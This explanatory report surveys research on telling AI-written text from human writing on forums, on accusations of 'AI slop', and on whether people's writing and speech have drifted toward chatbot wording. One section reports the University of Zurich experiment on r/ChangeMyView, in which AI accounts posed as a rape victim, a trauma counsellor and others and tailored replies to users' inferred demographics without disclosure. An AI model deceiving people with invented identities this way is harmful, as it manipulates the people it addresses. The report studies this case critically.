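The majority vote was wrong about one of the 300 articles and never flagged a human one. With 150 human articles, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 2%. Individual readers wrongly flagged 5.6% of human articles on average. One reader took slang and contractions as signs of human writing, and so missed most of the articles by o1-pro, an OpenAI model that used both.

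Voting helps because readers rarely make the same mistake. If five readers each wrongly flag 5.6% of human articles and their errors are independent, at least three of them will flag about one human article in 600. But voting does not help if the readers are guessing. If each wrongly flags 52%, the majority wrongly flags 54%. Agreement among several untrained users is therefore little evidence that a comment is AI-generated, especially since forum users can see one another's accusations before making their own.

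Even a skilled reader working alone would make many wrong accusations. If 3% of a forum's comments were AI-written and a reader caught 93% of them but wrongly flagged 4% of the rest, about 58% of the reader's accusations would be wrong. Five readers would be safer, but they cost $10 per article at the study's rates. The researchers consider human review impractical for moderating forums.

The study did not test social media posts, where readers would have far less text to judge. Pangram and GPTZero gave the researchers free access to their detectors, and Russell has since become an intern at Pangram, according to 404 Media's *AI fiction is easy to detect because it's stupid and bad*. These ties are a reason for some caution about the comparison between detectors, but the readers' results did not depend on either company.

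### Em dashes and other cues

The skilled readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, often words such as "crucial" and "testament". They mentioned sentence structure in 36%, including the "not only... but also" pattern and lists of exactly three things. They also noticed that everyone quoted in an AI article sounded alike. The unskilled readers treated any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, so they flagged many human articles.

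Specific words also misled the skilled readers when human authors used them. Such cues can also go out of date. The study was completed in January 2025, and its guide to the readers' cues described AI text as avoiding dashes. By May 2026, Brennan's *A Silver Lining of Slop* listed heavy use of em dashes among the signs of AI text in Hacker News and Reddit comments.

A cue that is more common in AI text can still be weak evidence that a comment is AI-written. Suppose 3% of a forum's 100,000 comments are AI-written, and em dashes appear in 60% of the AI comments and 10% of the human ones. Then 1,800 AI comments and 9,700 human comments contain an em dash, so only about 16% of the comments with one are AI-written.

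This leads to accusations against people who like dashes. In *Second time I've been accused of using AI to compose posts*, a member of the Straight Dope message board who says they have never used a chatbot describes being accused on Reddit because of em dashes. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* describes a Reddit user named Campbell who had to defend her comments against such accusations about a dozen times in five months. Neither person can prove they didn't use AI, but both accounts fit what the tests show about untrained readers.

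### The undisclosed accounts on r/ChangeMyView

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran a secret experiment with AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Unlike readers in detection experiments, the community's users did not know that some of the text might be AI-generated. Users award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view.

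For each post, models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 wrote 16 candidate replies. Another model picked the best, and the account posted it after a random delay. For some replies, a model had first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. A researcher read each comment before it went up.

The accounts collected more than 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of reputation. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reported that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments. Between 9% and 18% of the comments earned a delta, depending on how the models were prompted, compared with 3% of comments written by people. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* objected that the study did not control for other bots, so some of the users it persuaded may also have been AI.

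Participants in the simulated Reddit test had taken a lack of personality as a sign of AI, but many of the comments in the real Reddit experiment came from accounts with invented personal histories. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 comments released by moderators and found that 43% claimed a personal identity. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

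The comments did have patterns, but only someone who read through an account's history would have seen them. Half were between 200 and 256 words long, and they relied more on outside sources and were more adversarial than people's counterarguments on the same forum. The 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 threads, so a member reading one thread would almost never see two.

Some members may have been suspicious without saying so. They could have downvoted a comment, reported it or simply moved on, and the claim that nobody objected comes from the researchers. The researchers later told the community that Reddit itself had shadow-banned 21 of their first 34 accounts within two weeks, hiding their posts from other users. The new accounts' behaviour, rather than their wording, may have triggered the bans.

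Moderators told the community about the experiment on 26 April 2025. Sarah Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell, asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the community could work if they didn't.

### "AI slop" as an accusation

Miklian and Katsos (2026), in *That's AI Slop, You Bot!*, analysed 25 million comments posted on Hacker News and Reddit between 2023 and 2026. They sampled 7,500 apparent accusations of AI use and had a language model judge them. They also classified 300 confirmed accusations by what the accuser was doing, such as mocking the writer or protesting about AI in general. "Confirmed" means only that the comment was an accusation, not that the accused person had used AI.

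The share of accusations that used an insulting label rose more than tenfold on both sites, though this does not mean that accusations became ten times as common. "Slop" and phrases containing it made up 94% of the labels. The tone moved from mockery towards gatekeeping, meaning attempts to police what belongs on the site.

As a check, Miklian and Katsos tracked older words for inauthentic posts, such as "shill" and "astroturf", which suggest that someone is secretly paid to promote something. Use of those words did not rise in the same way, so a general growth in suspicion or rudeness is an unlikely explanation.

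They then compared 421 comments that had drawn an accusation with 2,048 similar comments that had not. On average, the accused comments did not have more of the features that separate AI text from human writing, and those features did not predict who was accused. If accusers were recognising AI text, the accused comments should have had more of these features.

Miklian and Katsos explain this with signalling theory. Fluent writing used to take effort, so readers could treat it as a sign of thought. Now that chatbots produce it easily, readers look for other signs that a writer is genuine, and accusing someone becomes a way to enforce a group's standards and show that one belongs to it. On this view, the accusations can spread even if they are usually wrong, and better detectors would not stop them.

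### Whether accusations are gatekeeping

Some accusations are certainly false. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) found online reviewers who called a 2018 book and a 2019 book AI-generated or copied from ChatGPT, which did not exist when either came out. The reviewers seem to have meant that the writing was generic. Other reviewers in the study had better reasons, such as AI-generated pictures in a gardening book or an author who did not appear to exist.

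A simpler possible explanation for the rise of "slop" is that the word became fashionable. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) notes that Merriam-Webster made it the word of the year for 2025, and that anti-AI communities on Reddit have grown quickly. People who would once have written "this is ChatGPT" may now write "AI slop" and mean the same thing. The comparison with "shill" and "astroturf" cannot rule this out, because neither was a new word spreading at the time.

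The comparison of accused comments with others is stronger evidence, but nobody knows which comments were AI-generated. It shows that accusers were not responding to the measured features. This would mean the accusers were mostly wrong only if those features are good at identifying AI text in short comments, and earlier tests give reason to doubt that they are. On Reddit comments, Fast-DetectGPT separated GPT-4o from people by 1.15 standard deviations, but the newer GLM-5.2 by only 0.20.

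A rough calculation shows how much this matters. With 421 comments in one group and 2,048 in the other, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

√(1/421 + 1/2,048) ≈ 0.054 standard deviations

The comparison would therefore usually detect a difference of 0.15 or more. If half of the accused comments and none of the others were AI-written, and the features worked about as well as Fast-DetectGPT, the groups would differ by about 0.58 if GPT-4o had written the AI comments and by 0.10 if GLM-5.2 had. The comparison would almost certainly detect the first difference but would miss the second about half the time. The result is therefore good evidence that accusers were not catching large numbers of older chatbots' comments, but weak evidence about newer ones.

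Accusers may also use evidence that the features leave out. An accuser may have noticed that the account posted five similar replies within ten minutes, or that the comment ignores the question. People also don't post every suspicion they have. Hacker News asks users to flag bad comments without replying, so careful users may leave no accusation to count. Moderators may also delete the most obvious AI comments, which would leave a larger share of mistaken accusations in the data.

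If accusations are a way of gatekeeping, newcomers and people with unpopular opinions should be accused more often than established members who write in the same style. Running a strong classifier such as Pangram on accused and unaccused comments of at least 50 words would help to separate gatekeeping from honest error.

Researchers could also test the claim that better detectors would not reduce accusations by counting accusations on the EA Forum before and after 3 July 2026, when it began labelling AI text automatically. If users mainly want to know who wrote a post, accusations against unlabelled posts should have fallen.

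## Whether public writing has moved toward model output

Readers and detectors both rely on differences between human and chatbot writing to identify AI-generated text. Since ChatGPT's release, wording typical of chatbots has become more common in scientific papers, news and web pages. There is less evidence from forums, and it is more mixed. Chatbots wrote or edited some of the text in all of these sources, so a change in average wording doesn't show that people's own writing has changed.

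### Forums

The clearest forum evidence comes from Stack Exchange. In *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, Liu (2026) analysed 3.8 million answers posted between January 2019 and March 2024 on 170 of the network's sites, excluding Stack Overflow. Liu counted 56 words that earlier research had linked to language models, such as "crucial", "ensure" and "furthermore". Use of these words began to rise in early 2023, reached about 14% above its earlier trend by spring, and stayed there.

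Any set of words can become more or less common over time, so Liu also built 1,000 lists of ordinary words that had been about as common as the 56. The largest increase in any of these lists was about 7%. Formal words outside the 56, such as "however" and "appropriate", ended slightly below their trend in the main analysis, so a general shift towards formal writing is unlikely to explain the rise in the 56.

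Only 5.6% of answers had contained any of the 56 words before the rise. On the third of sites where people had edited the fewest answers before ChatGPT, use of the words rose about 29% compared with similar ordinary words, but it did not rise on the third with the most editing. The difference depended on how often authors revised their own answers. Perhaps people on sites with that habit used ChatGPT less, but Liu had no data on who used it.

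Evidence from Reddit discussions is weaker. In August 2026, Liu reported that conservative but not progressive Reddit users had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT's release. *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (Liu, 2026) withdrew that finding in November. The study covered 6.06 million comments from r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal, and its measure of similarity between pairs of comments gave longer comments higher scores regardless of content. Conservatives' comments in r/AskConservatives had shrunk from about 109 words in 2019 to about 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking, and this levelling off looked like a sudden change in style.

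When Liu compared only comments of similar length, the effect almost disappeared, and the remainder was well within the range of chance. Conservative and progressive comments became more alike between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT. But the corrected measure mainly measures the comments' meaning, so it could miss people replacing "use" with "utilize".

The only counts for Hacker News are informal. A user called Symbiote calculated that 0.9% of comments contained an em dash in 2022 and 1.4% in 2025. The share had already risen from 0.5% to 0.9% between 2010 and 2019. Marginalia's *New accounts on HN 10x more likely to use EM-dashes* (2026) reports that new accounts used them far more than others in a February count. This suggests accounts posting AI text caused much of the recent rise, though nobody checked who wrote the comments for either count.

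The best-known study of falling variety in writing, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), also includes Reddit, but it used short stories rather than discussions. The researchers collected 318,490 stories from r/WritingPrompts, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers. They scored each text's complexity, using measures such as how varied its vocabulary was and how far apart grammatically linked words stood, and then calculated how much the scores varied among the texts from each month.

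Variation fell in all three collections after ChatGPT's release. It dropped immediately in the news articles and declined gradually in the Reddit stories. The abstracts had been growing more alike since 2018, and that trend sped up. The researchers also used Binoculars to estimate each month's share of AI text, and this share helped predict later variation in the stories and abstracts but not in the news articles.

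The prediction for the Reddit stories is fragile because the test estimated about 41 quantities from 62 months of data. Length may also be a problem, as it was in Liu's withdrawn study. Some of the vocabulary measures depend on text length, so variation would also fall if stories became more similar in length. Stories could become more like one another without becoming more like a chatbot's.

### Scientific papers, news and the web

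Scientific writing has the longest record of change. Researchers look for "excess vocabulary", words that appear much more often than their earlier trend would predict. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues studied millions of biomedical abstracts this way and found that the excess in 2024 was larger than any during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) tested eight of their words on abstracts from medRxiv, where medical researchers post papers before peer review. The odds that an abstract contained at least one of the eight were about four times as high after ChatGPT's release as before it.

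Word counts alone can make a change of subject look like a change of style. To avoid this, Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, compared papers on language technology with passages rewritten by GPT-3.5. They used 37,760 papers, 20,259 of them from 2020 to 2022 and the rest from mid-2023 to the end of 2024. They had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from the older papers, using prompts that their colleagues and students used for their own writing.

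Some words, such as "prompt", became more common in the newer papers because the field had new subjects. Others were general words that GPT-3.5 also added when it rewrote the old passages. The newer papers used "utilize" and "comprehensive" more, and "use" and "good" less. The overlap with GPT-3.5's word choices is good evidence that the papers moved towards its style. But the difference between old and new papers was much smaller than the difference between original and rewritten passages. A set of 24 features explained 5.6% of the variation in the first comparison and 29% in the second, although the two statistical models were not identical.

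*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) has a much longer baseline. It analyses the full text of 14,262 papers published from 1982 to 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. Between 2021–23 and 2024–26, average word length rose from 5.36 to 5.63 letters, and reading-ease scores fell by about a quarter. Both changes were larger than those between any earlier pair of consecutive three-year periods.

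To check that more than the subject matter had changed, the researchers tested whether a program could tell the two periods apart using only function words such as "of", "this" and "while". It had an AUROC of 0.86, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.58 when they split an earlier six-year period in the same way.

However, words had started getting longer in about 2022, and CHI 2024 was the first conference whose authors could have used chatbots widely. Kosch and colleagues conclude that chatbots sped up an existing trend. The conference also replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021, and it grew quickly, bringing in new authors who may write differently from established ones.

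Miletić and Falk mostly found less varied vocabulary in newer papers and rewritten passages, but Kosch and colleagues found that vocabulary in CHI papers became about 19% more varied by a measure that allows for length. Kosch and colleagues also measured how often papers shared four-word phrases, which is a more direct test of whether papers are becoming alike. In samples of 25 papers a year, the share of phrases found in at least two papers stayed between 0.37% and 0.41% in the 2010s, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and fell back to 0.39% in 2026. CHI papers have therefore moved towards some habits of chatbots without clearly becoming more uniform.

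Changes outside science are usually smaller. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that words favoured by AI became more common in news writing while similar ordinary words did not. The increase was smaller than in scientific English. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) counted em dashes in 146,239 press releases from members of the US Congress. The rate was steady from 2021 to 2024 and about doubled in 2025, after an election that had also brought in new staff.

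Pew Research Center found that words it considers typical of AI rose from 11.9 per 10,000 words in web pages published in early 2023 to 26.0 in those published in early 2026. Em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 over the same period. Pangram flagged about a third of the dated pages in the study, so AI-generated text could account for most of the rise without any change in how people write.

### Two explanations for the same numbers

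A word may become more common because chatbots write or edit more of the text, or because people who read a lot of AI text start using the word in their own unassisted writing, which is called absorption. Word frequencies alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

Suppose that before 2022 people used a word 10 times per million words, that models use it 400 times per million, and that it now appears 30 times per million. If people's own use has not changed and models write a share p of the text, then

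10 × (1 − p) + 400 × p = 30

so p = 20/390, or about 5%. But the figure would also be 30 if models wrote nothing and people had tripled their own use of the word. Many combinations between these extremes fit equally well:

| People's own use, per million words | Share of text written by models | Overall use, per million words |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1% | 30 |
| 20 | 2.6% | 30 |
| 30 | 0% | 30 |

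A larger collection would measure the 30 more precisely but would not show which row is right.

If documents are long, the share that contain the word can help show whether the rise comes from models or from people using the word more themselves. Suppose each paper has 10,000 words and is written either entirely by a model or entirely without one. If models account for the rise, 5% of papers use the word about four times each and the rest rarely use it, so about 14% of papers contain it. If everyone has tripled their use, about 26% of papers contain it. For 100-word forum comments, the share is about 0.3% in both cases, so the test is much less useful for them than for scientific papers. Even in papers, it works poorly if many authors use a chatbot for a few paragraphs.

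Comparing several words can also help. If 5% of the text comes from models, a second word that people use 10 times per million words and models use 40 times should rise only to about 11.5. If it has tripled to 30, AI text cannot fully explain the increase. But this test requires knowing how often the models people use would produce each word in that kind of writing, which varies with the model and the prompt.

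A small amount of AI text could produce a measurable rise on Stack Exchange. If chatbots used Liu's 56 words ten times as often as people did, a 14% rise would require only about 1.6% of the text to be AI-written. Liu found the same difference between lightly and heavily edited sites among both established authors and newcomers, so changes in who was posting don't seem to explain the pattern. This doesn't rule out AI-written text, since established authors can use chatbots too.

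Authors' own disclosures haven't settled the question either. Authors declared using generative AI to prepare only 3.6% of the medRxiv papers posted in 2025, but some who use it probably do not say so.

Morteza Dehghani, who oversaw the University of Southern California study, told Axios for *AI is changing how we write and speak* that even people who don't use chatbots "start writing more like LLMs". Sourati, the study's lead author, suggests in Grimmett's article *AI may be making us think and write more alike* that people may feel pressure to write like those around them in order to seem credible. This is plausible, but the team's study of stories, news and abstracts did not identify which authors used AI, so it cannot show that non-users changed. Better tests look at people speaking or writing without a chatbot's help.

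### What writing with a chatbot does to a text

Experiments show that AI use alone can produce many of the changes found in the large collections. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports an experiment in which 100 native English speakers in the United States wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Of these, 45 were randomly assigned to write without a language model, and the other 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked.

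The researchers classed 28 of the 55 participants as light users, who had the model write less than 40% of the essay or none of it, and the other 27 as heavy users. Heavy users' essays contained about 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays written without a model, and the share that took no side was 69% higher. Heavy users felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the result. Light users' essays resembled those written without a model.

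Access to the model was random, but people chose how heavily to use it. Those who had it do most of the writing may already have had weaker opinions or less interest in the task, which could explain some of the difference in how many essays took a side. Comparing all 55 people with access to the other 45 would avoid this, but would mix heavy users with people who had hardly used the model.

Rewriting experiments avoid the problem because they compare two versions of the same text. Sourati and colleagues had three models polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. In most cases the texts became more alike in complexity, and where the change was statistically significant, variation fell by 21% to 50%. These percentages apply only to the rewritten texts and don't measure change across Reddit as a whole.

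Heavy AI use by a few people would be hard to see in a forum's averages. If one comment in 20 came from a heavy user, and the effect were the same as in the essays, pronouns would be only about 2.5% rarer across the forum. An ordinary change in topics could easily hide a drop that small.

### Writers moving away from AI style

Some words that became known as signs of AI later declined. According to Kosch and colleagues, Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta found that several such words became much rarer in academic writing after early 2024, when people began to discuss them publicly, while "significant" kept rising. In CHI papers, "delve" similarly rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026, while "underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 to 1.23 over the same years. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) found the same sharp rise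 and later decline of "delve" in scientific abstracts.

Avoidance is one explanation, but *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) points out that a fall in a word's frequency cannot show whether people stopped using it in their own writing or deleted it from chatbot drafts. Later GPT models also used "delve" much less than early ones, so the word could have declined even if nobody had tried to avoid it.

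Some people say they avoid signs of AI writing. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Axios that he now tries to keep em dashes out of his writing because readers might take it for AI. Counting em dashes cannot show whether a writer avoids them on purpose or never used them.

Following the same writers over time gives better evidence. Doshi and Li (2025), in *Writing in Symbiosis*, studied 2,100 people who posted on the chat platform Discord both before and after ChatGPT's release. They trained GPT-2 only on text from before 2022, then measured how much better Llama 3, a newer model, predicted each writer's messages than this GPT-2 did. A rising gap suggests that someone's writing is becoming more like text from the chatbot era.

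The researchers then grouped writers by how this gap and six other features of their style had changed. About 18% had moved towards the newer style, 21% had moved away from it or kept their distance, and 41% had changed only moderately while writing more about AI. The remaining 20% fitted none of these groups. The average gap rose 23% by mid-2023, then fell 18% from its peak by the end of 2024, leaving it about 1% above where it had started.

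Doshi and Li call the second group "Resistors" and attribute the later fall partly to people avoiding a style that had become stigmatised. But they did not ask the writers about their reasons or know which of them used chatbots. A person's messages may have moved towards the newer style because they absorbed it or pasted in AI text, or away from it because they started chatting more casually.

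## Whether people pick up model wording when they write or speak unaided

Word counts in public writing cannot show whether people have picked up chatbot wording or used a chatbot to write or edit the text. Researchers have therefore run experiments in which people speak with no chatbot present, and have studied unscripted speech, where people cannot paste in chatbot text. People keep using a chatbot's words shortly after talking to it, and podcast speakers used some words typical of ChatGPT more often after its release. The increases in speech were small, and at least one of them later reversed.

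### How wording could pass from a chatbot to a person

People tend to match the style of whoever they are talking to, mostly without noticing. Linguists call this accommodation. A customer whose mechanic keeps saying "gearbox" may start saying it instead of "transmission", then go back to "transmission" the next day. Accommodation alone therefore need not change how someone writes elsewhere.

Repetition can have a longer-lasting effect, because a word becomes a little easier to recall each time people read or hear it. This process is called entrenchment. Someone who sees "crucial" in chatbot replies every day may think of it before "important". Entrenchment doesn't require a conversation, so reading AI-generated posts on a forum could have the same effect.

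Words also spread from person to person, so someone who never uses a chatbot could pick up its wording from colleagues who do. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) illustrated this in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* with a simulation in which speakers copy their neighbours' words, except for one speaker who never changes its own. When that speaker had many connections, its word spread widely, even to speakers who had no direct contact with it. A popular chatbot resembles that speaker because it talks to millions of people and keeps the same verbal habits with all of them. The simulation shows that chatbot wording could spread this way, but not how much it does in practice.

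### Matching a chatbot's style during a conversation

People seem to accommodate chatbots about as much as they accommodate one another. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, analysed up to 5,000 real ChatGPT conversations in each of eight languages. Blevins measured convergence on a feature, such as the use of a negative word, as

convergence = P(reply has the feature, if the previous message had it) − P(reply has the feature)

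If 30% of users' messages contain a negative word, but the share is 38% among messages that follow a ChatGPT reply containing one, the score is 0.08. A score of 0 means the other side's wording makes no difference. The table gives the English results for function words, such as pronouns and articles, and for the 100 most frequent nouns that passed a filter for having synonyms.

| Who is adapting to whom | Function words | Nouns |
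|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to its users | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| Users to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People to each other, everyday conversations | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People to each other, technical support chats | about 0.02 | about 0.10 |

ChatGPT adapted to its users about twice as much as they adapted to it on function words, and three times as much on nouns. It also adapted more than its users did in the other seven languages. Users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to each other, except on negative words, where users scored 0.081 with ChatGPT and people scored about 0 with one another.

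The scores did not rise consistently as conversations went on. Blevins cites a smaller study of 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o, in which users' pronoun use became more like the chatbot's over time but the other features of their language did not.

Chatbots other than ChatGPT also tend to copy their users. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had 16 versions of Gemma and Llama continue existing dialogues. The models often matched the preceding message more closely than the original human reply had. If a chatbot adopts much of its user's vocabulary, the user has less unfamiliar wording to absorb. But Reinhart and colleagues found that models keep some of their own style even when asked to write informally.

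Blevins studied only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the human conversations used for comparison were all in English. The analysis covers only users' conversations with the models, so it cannot show whether users later adopted any of the wording elsewhere.

### Whether the words outlast the conversation

Yakura and colleagues tested whether people pick up a chatbot's wording when they speak, in an online experiment with 496 people. In each of 12 rounds, participants read a chatbot's description of one of six pictures, guessed which picture it described, and then described the correct one aloud. The researchers had told the chatbot, which was based on GPT-4o, to use only one word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup" or "fix" and "repair". They randomly chose which word of each pair a participant saw.

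They then spent three minutes on arithmetic and pattern puzzles. Finally, without the chatbot, they described three new pictures aloud for an imagined future player.

During the game, participants used a given word 61% of the time if the chatbot had used it and 17% of the time if the chatbot had used its synonym. In the final descriptions, the figures were 58% and 23%, so about four fifths of the gap remained after the puzzles. When participants later had to choose between the two words for a picture, they picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Only 15 of the 496 participants said they had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

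Because the words were assigned at random, neither an existing trend nor a change of topic can explain the result. It is the clearest evidence that a chatbot can change the words people use when they speak unaided. But the whole study took place in one sitting, and the final task closely resembled the game, so participants may have kept saying "mug" because it had worked a few minutes earlier. "Mug" and "cup" are also everyday words that everyone in the study already used, and switching between them is a smaller change than adopting a word like "delve". The effect was similar in size to what other researchers have found in conversations between two people, which fits Blevins's results.

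### "Delve" in unscripted podcasts

Outside the laboratory, researchers have no control group that never encountered ChatGPT, so Yakura and colleagues, most of them at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, compared words instead. They first identified words typical of ChatGPT by having three OpenAI models polish scientific abstracts from before its release and noting which words became more common. "Delve" ranked first, followed by "underscore", "comprehend", "bolster" and "boast". In one set of abstracts, the odds that a text contained "delve" were about 380 times as high after GPT-3.5 had edited it.

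For each favourite, they then built a comparison called a synthetic control. It used words that the models neither favoured nor avoided, and whose use had changed in the same way as the favourite's over the six years before ChatGPT's release. A weighted average of how often people used these words predicts how often they would have used the favourite without ChatGPT. If the average predicts "delve" in 2% of podcast episodes in early 2024 and it appears in 2.88%, the estimated effect is a 44% increase.

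Their early work used academic talks on YouTube, a collection that now contains 360,445 videos from research institutions' channels. "Delve", "boast", "meticulous" and "swift" became more common in these talks too. But academics often speak from prepared notes, which ChatGPT may have helped to write, so the talks, like written text, don't reliably show whether people use these words unaided.

The researchers now rely mainly on podcasts. They kept only episodes in which at least two people took turns speaking, then used a program trained on human ratings to remove those that sounded scripted. The raters had listened for signs of unscripted speech, such as hesitations, repetitions and corrections, and the program was about 90% accurate. That left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours. The researchers transcribed all the audio with the same software because YouTube's transcripts showed a sudden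 rise in "um" in 2020, probably because YouTube changed its software.

The table shows how far the share of episodes containing "delve" was above or below its prediction.

| Podcast category | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data, to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all categories | +9% | −35% |

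In sports podcasts, use was 7% below the prediction in the first period. To check the science and technology result, the researchers repeated the calculation for 100 of the comparison words, and none departed from its prediction as much as "delve" did.

They also analysed 3,535 words in the science and technology podcasts. Of the 36 that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common than predicted and 8 less common, but the difference was statistically clear for only 13 of the 28 and 2 of the 8. One of those 2 was "underscore", which has kept becoming more common in papers at the CHI conference.

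The paper puts the median peak for these 36 words about 50% above prediction, but that takes each word at its highest point. The average change in trend was 0.030 a year on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Over the 18 months that the researchers analysed, this adds up to

10^(0.030 × 1.5) ≈ 1.11

or about 11% more use than the earlier trends would have produced. Most of these words are rare in conversation, so an 11% increase would be very hard to notice.

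### Scripts, topics and earlier trends

Earlier trends are the easiest alternative explanation to rule out for the podcasts, because the prediction for each word already follows its trend before ChatGPT. Yakura and colleagues also repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates, and the average change was almost zero every time.

Changes in what people talk about do not explain the increased use of "delve" or "meticulous" well either. Podcast speakers said "pandemic" more in 2020 and 2021, and "prompt" more after 2022, because they were discussing new topics. The words ChatGPT uses unusually often have no such connection to events or to AI.

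Scripted speech is harder to exclude. The program that removed scripted episodes judged only about twelve minutes from the middle of each one, while an episode counts as containing "delve" if anyone says it once. A host could read out an introduction drafted by ChatGPT and then talk freely for an hour. Suppose people say "delve" unaided in 2% of episodes, and a quarter of AI-written introductions contain it. AI-written introductions in about 3.6% of episodes would then be enough to produce the whole 44% rise. The researchers found almost the same rise after removing the podcasts that used the word most, so a few hosts didn't cause it, but many hosts could each be reading AI-written introductions occasionally.

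The later fall in "delve" is better evidence that speakers' own habits changed. Removing AI-written introductions could only return the word to its normal level, but its use fell an estimated 35% below the level predicted from data before ChatGPT's release. That estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 7% to 57%, and the prediction is less reliable by 2026. Newer OpenAI models also avoid the word, but only mildly. The odds of "delve" appearing in abstracts edited by GPT-5 were about 0.7 times those in the originals, so even podcasts scripted entirely by GPT-5 would probably not have produced a 35% drop. Speakers who had heard that "delve" was a sign of AI probably started avoiding it.

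A smaller study found a similar pattern with a different method. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, collected 1,326 episodes of 17 conversational podcasts, mostly about science and technology, with about 11 million words each from before and after 2022. They took an equal number of episodes from each podcast for both periods. They counted 20 words that earlier research had linked to AI and, for comparison, 87 synonyms.

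Fourteen of the 20 words became more common, five of them significantly: "surpass", "boast", "strategically", "align" and "significant". Six became less common, and the declines for "crucial" and "realm" were significant. The weighted average increase was about 23%, compared with a non-significant 3% for the synonyms.

These percentages are based on few uses of each word. "Surpass" went from about 16 uses to 41, and "boast" from about 9 to 23. "Delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, an increase that was not statistically significant. At 150 words a minute, a listener would hear "delve" once every 26 hours of talk instead of once every 38.

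Combined use of all 20 words rose 4%, from 214 to 223 uses per million words. The average increase of 23% is higher because its calculation limits the influence of common words such as "potential", which hardly changed. "Align" accounts for most of the 4%, and without it the increase is about 1%. Anderson and colleagues note that "align" may have risen because people now talk about aligning AI with human values. If forum members' writing had changed by the same 4%, these words would appear about one extra time in every 1,100 comments of 100 words.

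The study also does less to rule out earlier trends, because it compares two periods and doesn't track the words from year to year. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that many words now linked to AI were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, which may only have sped up the change. They listened to a sample episode of each podcast to check that it was unscripted, but could not remove every advertisement or prepared question.

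Lex Fridman's podcast interviews supplied about 21% of the words from before 2022 and 31% of those from after it, because the episodes had become longer, so some of the change could also come from the vocabulary of one host and his guests.

Podcast hosts and guests talk for a living or have something to promote, and many of those in the two studies work in science or technology. They probably encounter more AI text than most people. "Delve" rose much less in the sample of all podcast categories, which suggests that the science and technology results overstate how much model wording the general public has picked up.

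### Tests weeks after people stop using the chatbot

Nature's *Bland new world* (2026) reports that researchers also worry chatbots are making people's thinking more alike. Studies of this question sometimes retest people long after they have used the chatbot, but they measure ideas more than wording.

In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) recruited 61 university students for a week of creative tasks, such as listing unusual uses for a brick or proposing new features for virtual reality glasses. Everyone worked unaided on the first day. For the next five days, 31 worked with ChatGPT and 30 without it. Everyone worked unaided again on the seventh day and on the thirtieth, when they listed uses for a sponge.

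The researchers used a language model to score how similar students' answers were in meaning, with higher scores for more similar answers. The table shows the average score for the listing task.

| Day | Students given ChatGPT | Students working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no ChatGPT) | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 2 to 6 (ChatGPT for one group) | 0.45 to 0.59 | 0.30 to 0.48 |
| 7 (no ChatGPT) | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 30 (no ChatGPT) | 0.39 | 0.33 |

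ChatGPT's boost to the students' creativity scores had mostly disappeared by the seventh day, but the former ChatGPT users' answers were still slightly more alike than the other group's. They also shared more identical strings of text. The users' average overlap was between 5.9 and 8.7 while they had ChatGPT. On the thirtieth day, it was 2.34, compared with 1.45 for the other group.

Liu and colleagues describe the later answers as "AI-like", but they compared the students' answers only with one another, not with ChatGPT's. Five days of reading similar suggestions could make people think of similar uses for a sponge without changing how they write.

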